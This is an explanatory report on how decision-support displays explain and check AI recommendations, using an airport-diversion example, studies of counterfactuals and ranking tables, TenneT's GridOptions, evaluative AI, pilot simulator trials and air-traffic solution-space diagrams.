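### Rules for one case

For a single recommendation, a display can show just the rules that apply. In the airport example, one such rule is that B comes first as long as its weather score stays above 0.825 and nothing else changes. This helps explain why the system chose B and what would change its choice.

Real models rarely give such a tidy rule. In the fishing-vessel forest, a track follows one path through each of the 100 trees, so its classification depends on 100 rules, some of which may point to different classes. A method called Anchors looks for one short rule that keeps the output nearly fixed, whatever the values of the other features. People seem to find these rules hard to understand. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six explanation displays and found that participants understood Anchors worst, with an average comprehension score of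 23.0, against 41.2 for LIME.

A rule can also look more authoritative than it is. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations based on rules or examples persuaded people to rely on predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and did not significantly improve people's performance.

### Counterfactuals

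A good counterfactual is the smallest plausible change to the input that alters the output. Airport B leads airport A by 0.03 points, and weather has a weight of 0.4, so B loses first place if its weather score falls by more than 0.03/0.4, or 0.075, to below 0.825. The same calculation works for the other three features.

| Feature of B | Score now | A takes the lead if it falls below |
|---|---|---|
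| **Weather** | 0.9 | 0.825 |
| **Runway** | 0.7 | 0.600 |
| **Flight time** | 0.5 | 0.350 |
| **Medical care** | 0.8 | 0.500 |

All four are valid counterfactuals, and there are many more. A would also win if B's four scores fell to just under 0.86, 0.67, 0.48 and 0.79. That is a smaller change in straight-line distance than the one in weather alone (0.055 against 0.075), but a captain would probably rather watch one score than four.

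The definition therefore depends on what "smallest" means. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of an invented loan applicant who is 25 and earns €25,000. In one counterfactual, the applicant earns €40,000 more and is ten years older. In another, the applicant's income is the same but their age is 70. The second changes fewer features, but is useless to someone who wants a loan now.

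*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a way to avoid choosing a single criterion. The software discards any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every criterion, and the person weighs the rest. The method suits an engineer with an hour better than a controller with five minutes.

Very few methods give priority to plausibility, according to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025). DiCE, a popular method, lets the designer set an allowed range for each feature, which rules out impossible values such as a negative age. But separate ranges can still miss how features change together. Suppose rain lowers B's weather score to 0.85 and, by wetting the runway, lowers its runway score to 0.65. Both scores are above their thresholds in the table, but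 B's total drops to 0.715 and A wins. A captain who relied on the weather threshold alone would think B was still ahead.

With three airports, the display also has to establish which alternative the captain has in mind. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) points out that a choice between two options leaves only one alternative, but with more options somebody has to pick the comparison. The simplest solution is to ask the captain. A captain thinking of C would learn little from a threshold for A. For C to rank first, its weather score would have to rise from 0.5 to above 0.9 if nothing else changed.

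Because so many counterfactuals are valid, whoever designs the display can also choose the flattering ones. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. The lender doesn't mention a simpler counterfactual, that the model would have accepted her if she were a man. The researchers then simulated a provider who claimed to prefer counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but checking 100 turned up eight that revealed the deception. A hospital that buys a risk model could face the same problem if the supplier decides which counterfactuals clinicians see.

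Showing a range instead of a single point may help. In the airport example, the display would show that A is recommended for any weather score at B from 0 up to 0.825. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI. Some saw no explanation, and others saw feature importance, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. Only those shown ranges made significantly better estimates than those shown no explanation.

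The differences among the three kinds of explanation were not significant, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges work better than single points. Ranges also didn't make people better at predicting what the AI would do. They did lead people to let the AI decide more often when all the facts about a house were on the screen. This was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own, but the results don't show whether people could tell the AI's bad estimates from its good ones.

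### What-if controls

What-if controls let operators choose the changes themselves instead of relying on counterfactuals a designer selected, so they can test their own worries, such as fog at B. But they need to have a worry in mind, and they may pick changes that could never happen.

*VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a display for doctors who care for children after heart surgery, using a model that predicts complications. The display marks values outside the normal range for similar patients. When the doctor picks one, the software changes it to the nearest normal value and recalculates the risk. One doctor tried this with the two values that had the longest bars, an unusually long operation and an unusually long time on the heart-lung machine. Neither change noticeably altered the prediction, and the doctor concluded that other factors were still important.

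That is useful information about the model that the bars alone didn't show. But changing one value at a time cannot show what would happen if both were normal. This matters because long operations often involve a long time on the machine. The result, like a bar, describes the model rather than the patient, so it isn't medical advice.

People may trust such displays without understanding them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested six displays, including a curve that shows how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The curve had the highest trust score, 58.3, but its comprehension score was 23.9, almost as low as that of Anchors. LIME, which participants understood best, scored 50.2 for trust.

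### Similar past cases

An interactive display can show an operator some of the cases the system learned from, so the operator can judge whether the present case resembles them. The outcomes of those cases also give a rough idea of how likely the recommendation is to be right. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes the basic calculation, an average of the past outcomes that gives more weight to more similar cases. Suppose three earlier patients spent 4, 5 and 12 days in hospital, and the software rates their similarity to a new patient at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The plain average is 7 days, but the weighted average is (0.9 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.3 × 12) / 2.0, or 5.6 days. If the model predicted 15 days for the new patient, the operator would have reason to check the prediction.

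Past cases can also show that the system has little evidence for a recommendation. In the treatment displays in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a clinician selects a plan for fluids and for drugs that raise blood pressure, and sees how often other clinicians chose it for similar patients. If fewer than 10 out of 100 did, the display gives no recommendation. It also shows whether clinicians mostly took the same action or varied. A plan that 80 out of 100 clinicians chose may still have been a poor one, so the display has to show outcomes as well as choices.

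The main weakness of showing similar cases is the measure of similarity. Two tissue samples can look alike to a neural network but differ in the one respect that matters for the diagnosis. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) reports on an image search that let pathologists specify which kind of similarity they wanted. They found the retrieved images more useful for diagnosis and trusted the algorithm more, with no loss of accuracy but no reported gain either. They also used the controls to test the algorithm and work out whether a mistake was the algorithm's or their own. This gave them more ability to challenge the system than a fixed list of similar cases would.

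### From a bar back to the raw data

None of these tools helps much if the input is wrong, as when B's weather report is out of date. To catch the error, the operator has to trace the bar back to the measurement behind it.

Many of the model's features in *VBridge* are summaries, such as the average or trend of a child's pulse during surgery, and doctors don't normally think in those terms. Clicking a feature shows the original readings as a line chart, with the normal range shaded. The software also highlights the stretches that influenced the feature most, which it finds by replacing short stretches with a smooth line and recalculating the feature. The highlights show what shaped the feature, not what shaped the prediction. One doctor estimated that checking the records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

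The raw data can show that an alarming pattern is false. Cheng and colleagues found what looked like a cardiac arrest and traced it to a faulty sensor. A bar plot would have shown the readings as if they were real. The software did not detect the fault either, and the researchers note that spotting such errors still depends on clinicians' knowledge.

Raw data can also show what the model missed. One doctor opened the pulse chart and saw a sudden drop, which he took to be a rescue during the operation. The software had mostly highlighted a later period. He thought the model should have taken the drop into account as well, but he still judged the prediction trustworthy.

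In a second case, a doctor with 20 years' experience looked through the records first and thought complications unlikely. The model predicted a high risk of lung complications. The longest bars in the display included two blood measurements she had not considered, and after checking them in the records she changed her mind. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the child developed complications, so it is unclear whether she was right to do so. They acknowledge that starting from the prediction and looking for evidence can lead to confirmation bias, and they did not measure whether the doctors' decisions improved. Only four clinicians evaluated the display, and all had helped to design it.

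A project on cerebral palsy adopted a similar design after clinicians rejected a risk score on its own. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinician was troubled when the AI system gave an infant a 1% risk with no explanation, even though she had reached the same conclusion. She wanted to compare its reasoning with her own. The developers added a graph with a separate prediction for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could rewatch the riskiest moments and judge the infant's movements themselves. This lets them disagree with the system on medical grounds without knowing how it works.

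### What users preferred

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested several of these ideas with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A model gave each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. In early interviews, screeners wanted to know how much each factor mattered, and some asked for what-if explanations.

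The researchers designed five screens. One listed factors with SHAP bars, and another let screeners change up to four factors and see the new score. Two described the model in general. The fifth showed similar past cases, but the researchers left it out of the trial because screeners objected. The screeners said their profession discourages judging one family by another, since this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

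Thirteen screeners then completed 73 case reviews in total. They called the list of bars helpful in 91.8% of the reviews and the what-if screen in 16.4%. They never chose the screen that ranked factors by their general importance. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners, who spend five to ten minutes on a case, had no time for several screens, and that a what-if screen helps only someone with a specific question. Some users also didn't know whether changing one factor, such as a child's age, would automatically change related ones, such as the child's age group. Screeners had already warned that people might mistake the what-if results for cause and effect.

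Even the popular screen confused one participant, who could not see why missing birth dates for two parents should lower a child's risk. The bars let the participant raise this reasonable challenge to the model.

*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes a display for operators at a Swedish pulp mill. The display is built around a forecast of the kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains in the pulp and has a target of about 30. It finds the five most similar past situations in which the value stayed between 27 and 32, and plots their sensor readings against the current ones. A bar chart beside the plot shows feature importance.

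Four of the five operators who tried the prototype preferred the combination for understanding the forecast. For deciding which adjustment to make, three chose the counterfactuals alone and one chose both. But the researchers used "counterfactuals" to mean similar past situations rather than the smallest changes that would fix the forecast. So the study mainly supports showing past cases, which these operators already look up, sometimes as far back as a year. They wanted to know more about each past situation, such as when it happened and what outside factors were involved, because sensor readings alone didn't show whether it was truly similar. The prototype had some sensor names wrong, which Zhang and colleagues discovered too late to correct, so the operators could not fully test it on a real problem.

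Both groups favoured displays that matched how they already worked. Screeners list risk and protective factors when they discuss a case, and mill operators compare charts. People who build models have other habits. *A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning* (Lopes, Soares and colleagues, 2025) reports that six users with machine-learning experience found a tool with many linked views very useful.

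Neither the screeners' trial nor the mill study measured whether people made better decisions. The screeners' cases used synthetic data, so there were no real outcomes to compare with. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition. Zytek and colleagues also ran the trial with 12 data and social scientists with no child welfare experience. The scientists liked the bars as much as the screeners did, and called them helpful in 90.7% of reviews. But they reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One scientist who could not make sense of a case deferred to the score.

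## How can a display show why one option ranks above another?

A captain who doubts the recommendation of airport B probably has airport A in mind, so a useful display would explain why B scored higher than A. If each airport's score is a weighted sum, the display can subtract A's score from B's on each criterion and multiply the difference by that criterion's weight. The results add up to B's lead.

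| | Weather | Runway | Flight time | Medical care | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B's score minus A's** | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 | |
| **Weight** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| **Contribution to B's lead** | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

B is ahead of A on weather and medical care and behind on runway and flight time. Without the medical term, A would win by 0.02. But in the bar plot of B alone, the medical care bar is only +0.013, because C's even better score raises the average. A captain reading that plot would have little reason to check the medical score, although B's first place depends on it.

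The reasons one option ranks above another depend on which two are compared. Option B scores 0.16 higher than option C, and weather accounts for the whole gap because the differences in the other three terms cancel out. A display therefore has to let the captain choose which two options to compare.

### How little it takes to reverse the order

A slight change in the weights could erase B's lead even if nothing changed at the airports. Suppose the captain thinks flight time deserves more weight and weather less. B is 0.3 ahead of A on weather and 0.4 behind on flight time, so moving weight from weather to flight time reduces B's lead by 0.7 times the amount moved. B leads by 0.03, so moving 0.03/0.7, or about 0.043, produces a tie. The weight for weather would fall from 0.4 to 0.357, and the weight for flight time would rise from 0.2 to 0.243.

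| Weight moved from | To | Amount that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical care** | Flight time | 0.033 |
| **Weather** | Flight time | 0.043 |
| **Medical care** | Runway | 0.043 |
| **Weather** | Runway | 0.060 |

Hardly anyone could explain why weather should have a weight of 0.40 rather than 0.36. A and B are nearly tied, but a ranked list with only first, second and third place doesn't show this.

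C needs a much larger shift in the weights to rank first. With weights of 0.1 for weather, 0.1 for runway, 0.3 for flight time and 0.5 for medical care, C scores 0.74, B 0.71 and A 0.57. Those weights could be reasonable if a passenger is having a heart attack, so a captain might choose C after all.

### Ranking tables with adjustable weights

Some displays let people change the weights and see how the ranking changes. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) describes a table that shows each option as a row with a stacked bar. The length of each coloured segment is a score times its weight, so the length of the whole bar is the total. The width of a column's header sets that column's weight. If the captain widened the flight-time column and the other three shrank in proportion, A would overtake B once flight time had about 26% of the total weight. The table re-sorts immediately and briefly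 uses green to mark options that moved up and red to mark those that moved down.

Stacked bars make it hard to compare options on one criterion, because only the first segment starts at the same place in every row. LineUp lets users align the bars on any criterion. They can also take a snapshot of the ranking, change the weights in the copy, and follow lines from each option's old rank to its new one.

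The scores also involve judgement. Suppose A is 20 minutes away and B is 40, and the designer scored those times 0.9 and 0.5. A different designer might give 20 minutes a score of 1 and 50 minutes a score of 0. A would then get 1.0 for flight time and B 0.33, and A would win by about 0.02 with the weights unchanged. LineUp has an editor for these conversions and hatches the bars that use a non-linear one, so the reader can at least see where one was used.

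In a small qualitative study, Gratzl and colleagues found that people could solve complex ranking tasks quickly with LineUp. LineUp is therefore usable, but the tasks did not involve a recommendation that might be wrong.

People often find it easier to say which option they prefer than to put a number on a criterion. *DARE*, by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, describes a tool called Podium, in which the user ranks a few familiar options and the software infers criterion weights that fit the ranking. Podium is one of the few visual decision tools that use AI. A review cited in *DARE* found AI methods in only 5 of 88 such tools, and most of the 88 simply add up scores.

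Chatzimparmpas and Dimara object that all these tools assume people know their criteria at the start, whereas in many real decisions the criteria emerge or change along the way. Dragging the four columns around will not show the captain that B has no stairs that fit the aircraft. A table that let the captain add a column would help a little, but someone would still have to think of checking for stairs.

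### Comparisons that need no weights

An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A fourth airport, D, might score 0.5 for weather, 0.6 for runway, 0.5 for flight time and 0.7 for medical care. B matches D on flight time and scores higher on everything else, so no positive weights could put D above B. A display could remove D without the captain having to set priorities.

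The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. A, B and C are on it because A has the best runway and flight time, B the best weather and C the best medical care. The order of these three depends entirely on the weights.

A trade-off plot shows why one option ranks above another by drawing each option as a point, with one criterion on each axis. With two criteria, the Pareto front is easy to see as the outer edge of the points. With more, the plot can mislead because it leaves some criteria out. If the axes are weather and flight time, A beats C on both, so C seems to have no advantage. The captain would need another plot, with medical care on one axis, to see where C is better.

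### Rankers without explicit weights

The calculations so far need weights that a person can read. A neural network has many internal weights, but no single one represents how much a factor such as the weather counts in the ranking.

If the network gives each airport a score, software can calculate SHAP bars for A and B and subtract one set from the other. In the weighted sum, this gives exactly the breakdown above because the average airport cancels out. In a network, the differences still add up to the gap between the two scores, but the choice of baseline can affect how the gap is divided among the features. A more direct test is to replace B's runway with A's, run the network again and see how much B's score changes. If features interact and are swapped one after another, the order affects how much change is attributed to each, and averaging over all orders amounts to SHAP with A as the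 baseline.

Some ranking models learn from pairs, such as which of two tennis players won, and output how strongly one option is preferred to the other instead of scoring each option separately. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a model can place A above B, B above C and C above A. A display can't show this cycle as a ranked list or explain it by giving each option a score.

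Pref-SHAP reveals each feature for both options at once and measures how much the preference changes. Ordinary SHAP would treat airport A's weather and airport B's weather as separate features, and could give different explanations depending on which airport came first. Pref-SHAP shows weather as a single bar, and swapping the airports only reverses its sign. Hu and colleagues, who developed the method, found its results more informative than those of SHAP applied to a single score, on both synthetic and real data. For an operator, the most useful output might be a warning that the preferences are circular, because the top-ranked option is then arbitrary.

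Shapley values can also summarise a ranker as a whole. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses them to find which criteria matter most to people who review papers. It fits a model to each possible group of criteria and checks how well that model predicts the reviewers' overall scores. The same method could help a hospital check whether a ranker generally weights criteria sensibly, but it can't explain why the ranker placed B above A in a particular case.

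None of these methods gives the operator a weight to adjust. One possible design has the network estimate the scores, such as how good the weather at B will be on arrival, and then combines them in a weighted sum. The captain could see and change the weights, but the ranking might be less accurate if the criteria interact in ways that a sum cannot capture.

### How GridOptions builds its menu

TenneT's GridOptions tool avoids asking for weights by trying a great many of them. A plan in this tool specifies how the substations are connected in each hour of the next day. Viebahn and colleagues describe how the software gets from all possible connections to a short menu:

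1. It calculates the load on every line for each allowed configuration and each hour, both with all equipment working and after the failure of any single element. It uses a simplified load calculation, since the exact one would be too slow.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within the safety limits, giving priority to those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. It links the remaining configurations into a network of possible days, in which each step has a cost for line loading and for switching. The cheapest path through the network is a plan. The software draws many random sets of weights for these costs and finds the best few plans for each.
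4. It groups plans that use the same substations, then picks the best in each group on each criterion, and the best on average. This usually leaves 20 to 30 plans for the day.
5. It recalculates the line loads for those plans with the full power-system software that operators already use.

The grouping matters because the 20 plans with the best totals might all be small variations on one idea.

Searching with weighted sums can miss compromises. Suppose one plan scores 1 on safety and 0 on simplicity, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. Neither of the others dominates the third plan, but it can never rank first, because one of them always has a weighted score of at least 0.5. GridOptions keeps several plans for each set of weights, so it would find the third plan.

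In *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) criticise the tool for applying its criteria at several stages, which makes it hard to measure the effect of each. An operator who wonders why a familiar plan is missing from the menu would have the same difficulty.

In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) used a newer method from TenneT to calculate the whole Pareto front for one badly congested day. They compared plans on four criteria: the worst line loading after a single failure, how far the plan splits up the substations, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent outside the normal configuration. Within the limits they set on splitting and switching, the front contained 163,807,652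 plans. Those plans had only 83 different combinations of values, so an operator would have 83 trade-offs to consider. The researchers suggest first picking out the plans that prevent overloads, then choosing among those by the other criteria.

Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which improves a set of plans by repeatedly combining and altering them. The best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs and no plan that prevented overloads, although the full set included one that did so with one configuration change. An operator who saw only the plans from the evolutionary search could easily have concluded that overloads were unavoidable and paid power stations to change their output. The researchers studied a single day, treated the forecasts as certain and did not compare their results with GridOptions.

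Even a complete front covers only the criteria in the model. If Airport D were the only one open all night, it would be worth considering, but a display that had removed it for being worse than B would not show it. Bannmüller and colleagues therefore look for plans that differ from one another and cost at most 5% more than the cheapest. On a standard test network, most of these plans spread the load better than the cheapest one, although the model did not include that goal. For some other goals, such as staying close to the normal configuration, the search found few or no improvements.

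In a second round, the method takes the ten plans that an operator ranks highest and searches for similar ones. This produced plans that did better on several of the unmodelled goals. But the researchers simulated the operator with formulas, and a real operator may not give such consistent feedback.

### From the overview table to the switches

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded operators using GridOptions and divided the work into 20 steps. The operator chooses the day and the data, then looks at the overview table for the default plan of no switching. If some hours are congested, the operator opens a second table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.

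Next, the operator adds the alternative plans to the overview, picks a promising one and checks its line loadings in the same way. Finally, the operator views a drawing of the substation that shows exactly which switches to open or close. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew which switches to change.

This order lets the operator understand the problem before seeing any solutions. The display also connects each plan to physical equipment, so an operator who knows that a switch is out of order can reject a plan that relies on it. The operator can compare plans hour by hour and line by line, but the display doesn't break down one plan's lead over another as the airport table does.

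All eight senior operators who use the tool took part in the evaluation. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and the group scored 90 out of 100 for completion. Four operators made no mistakes, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. On a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, their average score was 69.2, which the researchers call moderate.

Only three of the eight participants rated usability and workload, giving them 91.7 out of 100 and zero, respectively. Two of the three were included because they had done especially well on the tasks, so the ratings may be more favorable than the whole group would have given. The workload rating of zero also suggests that the test was far less demanding than a difficult shift in the control room.

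The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation included no poor advice, and they suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with weaker solutions. The results so far show that operators can navigate the display and are fairly willing to use it, but not that they would catch a bad plan.

### The case for evaluative AI

GridOptions follows the idea of evaluative AI, which Miller (2023) proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. Most AI decision support nevertheless recommends a decision and defends it, as Bluster does.

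Miller argues that a recommendation takes control away from people and fixes their attention on one option, so they tend to accept or dismiss it without much thought. Miller also argues that adding an explanation does little, because many people don't study it and it usually defends the recommendation. Even a display that answers "why B and not A?" may give only the points in favour of B. The captain would see B's advantages in weather and medical care but not its shorter runway and longer flight.

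The other part is that experts usually form an early hunch and then test it. Miller cites research on trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Software could help by finding evidence against whatever option the person has in mind.

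Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion that lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that are reasonably likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the evidence for the other diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

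Miller recommends the approach only for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. TenneT's evening planning fits this description well, but it is much less obvious that the approach suits a controller with a few minutes to separate two aircraft.

Miller concedes that weighing evidence will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people may like it less. The extra effort may be small: *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) measured an average workload of 0.28 with evaluative AI and 0.275 with a recommendation alone. Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but hopes they will pay more attention to evidence about their own idea than to a defence of the machine's. In one early test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported more accurate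 decisions and less reliance on the AI, with slightly more under-reliance.

The number of options is a harder problem. Nobody can weigh the evidence on 163 million switching plans, or even on 83 in a busy control room, so somebody has to cut the list, as TenneT's staff did when they made a fixed shortlist. But choosing which three diagnoses to highlight is a kind of recommendation. If the right diagnosis is not among them, a doctor could weigh the evidence on all three perfectly and still be wrong. A sensible compromise would be to show a short list and let the operator add any other option, with the same kinds of evidence for and against it.

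### Pilots choosing where to divert

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested whether pilots decide differently when software recommends an airport than when it helps them throughout the flight. Much as in the airport example, their software scored each airport with a weighted sum over many criteria, but it penalised a shortfall, such as too little fuel, more than it rewarded a surplus.

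The researchers recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers. Each pilot handled three emergencies in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, using one of four versions of the software on a tablet. All versions had a map and a table of airports showing runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel.

The baseline version had nothing else and was available only in an emergency. The recommendation version, also limited to emergencies, sorted the table by score and marked up to three airports. The continuous version highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red from the start of the flight, but recommended nothing. The fourth version had these highlights during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

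In the first emergency, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and 31 pilots chose Casablanca. Pilots mostly made the same choices without AI, so it is hard to tell from these two cases whether the recommendations influenced them.

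The third emergency was designed to catch pilots who relied too much on the software. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the software recommended nearby Hanover. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of space. The software didn't take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. The researchers counted a pilot who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-reliant.

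| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved over the baseline, engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 1 of 8 | |
| **Recommendations** | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| **Continuous support** | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| **Both** | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Continuous support looks better than recommendations, but with eight pilots per group the study can't establish that (the same test on 6 of 8 against 3 of 8 gives a p-value of about 0.16). The clearer result is that the plain table, with no AI, led to the fewest errors.

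Two pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. This fits Miller's claim that recommendations fix people's attention. Yet half of the pilots with continuous support made the same mistake without seeing a recommendation. The highlights may have been responsible. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet and the software marked this in red. Pilots using the baseline version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Several with highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they knew the runway was fine. A display can therefore influence pilots' judgment even when it doesn't recommend an option.

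Pilots with recommendations alone decided no faster than those with continuous support. In the heart-attack case, pilots who had both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots who had both had already picked Casablanca as a fallback during normal flight, so the recommendation just confirmed their plan. In the Hamburg case, where there was no time pressure, pilots took about equally long with all four versions.

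Some pilots edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed, much as a LineUp user would drag a column. Several did this because their favourite airport was missing. They relaxed the criteria until it appeared and mistakenly took that as confirmation, even though they had changed the criteria to get that result. One pilot could not get the software to recommend their preferred airport and reconsidered the decision. Adjustable weights may be safer if the display also shows how far the user has moved them and which other options would rank first at the settings in between.

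Of the 32 pilots, 17 found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All 32 accepted the highlights, though these may have steered some of them towards Hanover. Thirty said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided.

The study has other limits besides its size. Each pilot flew alone, whereas airliners have two pilots who check each other. Only the Hamburg case tested over-reliance, and it always came last, after two recommendations that had worked out well. That order may have increased trust in the software, but it is realistic, because a good system will usually have given sound recommendations before it makes a mistake.

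The pilots' questions can guide designers of ranking displays. Four pilots asked how the software weighted its criteria, which a breakdown like the one for A and B would show. Seventeen asked exactly what the software had taken into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve.

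## Does showing safe and unsafe alternatives help air traffic controllers check advice?

A controller who gets a suggested heading for an aircraft must first check whether it keeps that aircraft far enough from others. During cruise, the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A solution-space display shows which actions currently meet that standard, regardless of what the AI recommends. The controller can find the recommended heading on the display and see whether it is safe.

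### How other aircraft rule out headings and speeds

The best-known version is the solution space diagram. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) explains its geometry. Suppose aircraft X is flying north at 480 knots. Aircraft Y is at the same altitude, 30 miles further north and 30 miles to the east, and is flying west at the same speed. Unless somebody acts, they will reach the same point in 3 minutes 45 seconds.

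The software first works out how X moves relative to Y, as if Y were standing still. X will come too close if its relative path crosses a circle with a radius of 5 miles around Y. The paths that cross it form a cone, with its point at X and its sides touching the circle. Y is 42.4 miles away, so each side of the cone is arcsin(5/42.4), or 6.8 degrees, from the straight line between the two aircraft. If Y were 10 miles away, the angle would be 30 degrees.

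But a controller can only change X's actual velocity, not its velocity relative to Y. The software therefore adds Y's velocity back, which moves the cone without changing its shape. It then keeps only the part of the cone between X's lowest and highest possible speeds. The result is a ring around X with a red zone across it. Direction from the centre shows heading, and distance shows speed. A line from the centre marks X's present velocity, and if its tip is in the red zone, X is heading for a conflict.

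At 480 knots, the red zone in this example covers every heading within 13.5 degrees of north. Turning 15 degrees right would take X behind Y, with 5.5 miles between them at the closest point. Changing speed alone would not work, because X would have to slow below about 378 knots or fly faster than 609. If X can only fly between 430 and 500 knots, the ring is red all the way across at its present heading, so the controller can see at once that X has to turn.

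Every other nearby aircraft adds its own red zone. Each zone points roughly towards its aircraft, and a wide zone means the aircraft is close. Any velocity in the clear part of the ring is safe, but controllers also want small turns and short detours, so they would normally look for a gap near the present heading or the direction of the next waypoint.

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes two related displays. One marks the stretches of a flight path where a conflict would occur, and the other marks where an aircraft could safely turn before rejoining its route. The paper also reports that EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht introduced a display based on the same idea as the diagram in 2024. That display helps controllers find their own solutions, so its use doesn't show how well such displays work for checking an AI's advice.

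### Checking a heading without knowing the model

Suppose software advises X to turn 10 degrees to the right. The tip of the line would still be in the red zone, and the two aircraft would pass 3.7 miles apart. The controller can reject this advice without knowing whether it came from a neural network, a list of rules or a colleague. A saliency heatmap could accurately show how a network arrived at the 10-degree turn without revealing that the turn is too small.

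The diagram is much less informative when the advice is safe. Turns of 15 and 20 degrees both avoid the conflict, and the diagram doesn't show why the software chose one over the other. It also doesn't show whether the software accounted for a storm ahead or the needs of the next sector. The diagram assumes that Y will keep flying straight at the same speed.

The display can also be wrong about safety if its data are wrong. In the system that Borst and colleagues studied, radar determines where aircraft appear on the screen, but the red zones depend on positions that the aircraft broadcast. The researchers cite field studies in which the two differed by up to 7.5 miles. Such an error moves a red zone sideways and can open a false gap, where a heading looks safe but leads to a loss of separation. An attentive controller might notice that the zone no longer points at the aircraft on the radar.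 This is hard when many zones overlap, and if the other aircraft is more than 50 miles away, the shift is too small to see.

Borst and colleagues tested whether people could catch such faults. Sixteen participants supervised automated advice in a simulator with the diagram. One version showed explicitly which aircraft each red zone belonged to, while the other left participants to work this out from the zone's shape and direction. In a complex traffic scenario, the explicit links helped participants detect and diagnose faults significantly better.

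This is some of the most direct evidence that a detail of a solution-space display can help people find errors behind a recommendation. But participants with the explicit links tended to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault, so they may have overridden good advice as well as bad. Since everyone had the diagram, the experiment did not test whether it is better than an ordinary radar screen.

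### The MAHALO experiment

The European project MAHALO compared advice with and without the diagram, as Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The project recruited 34 controllers and excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

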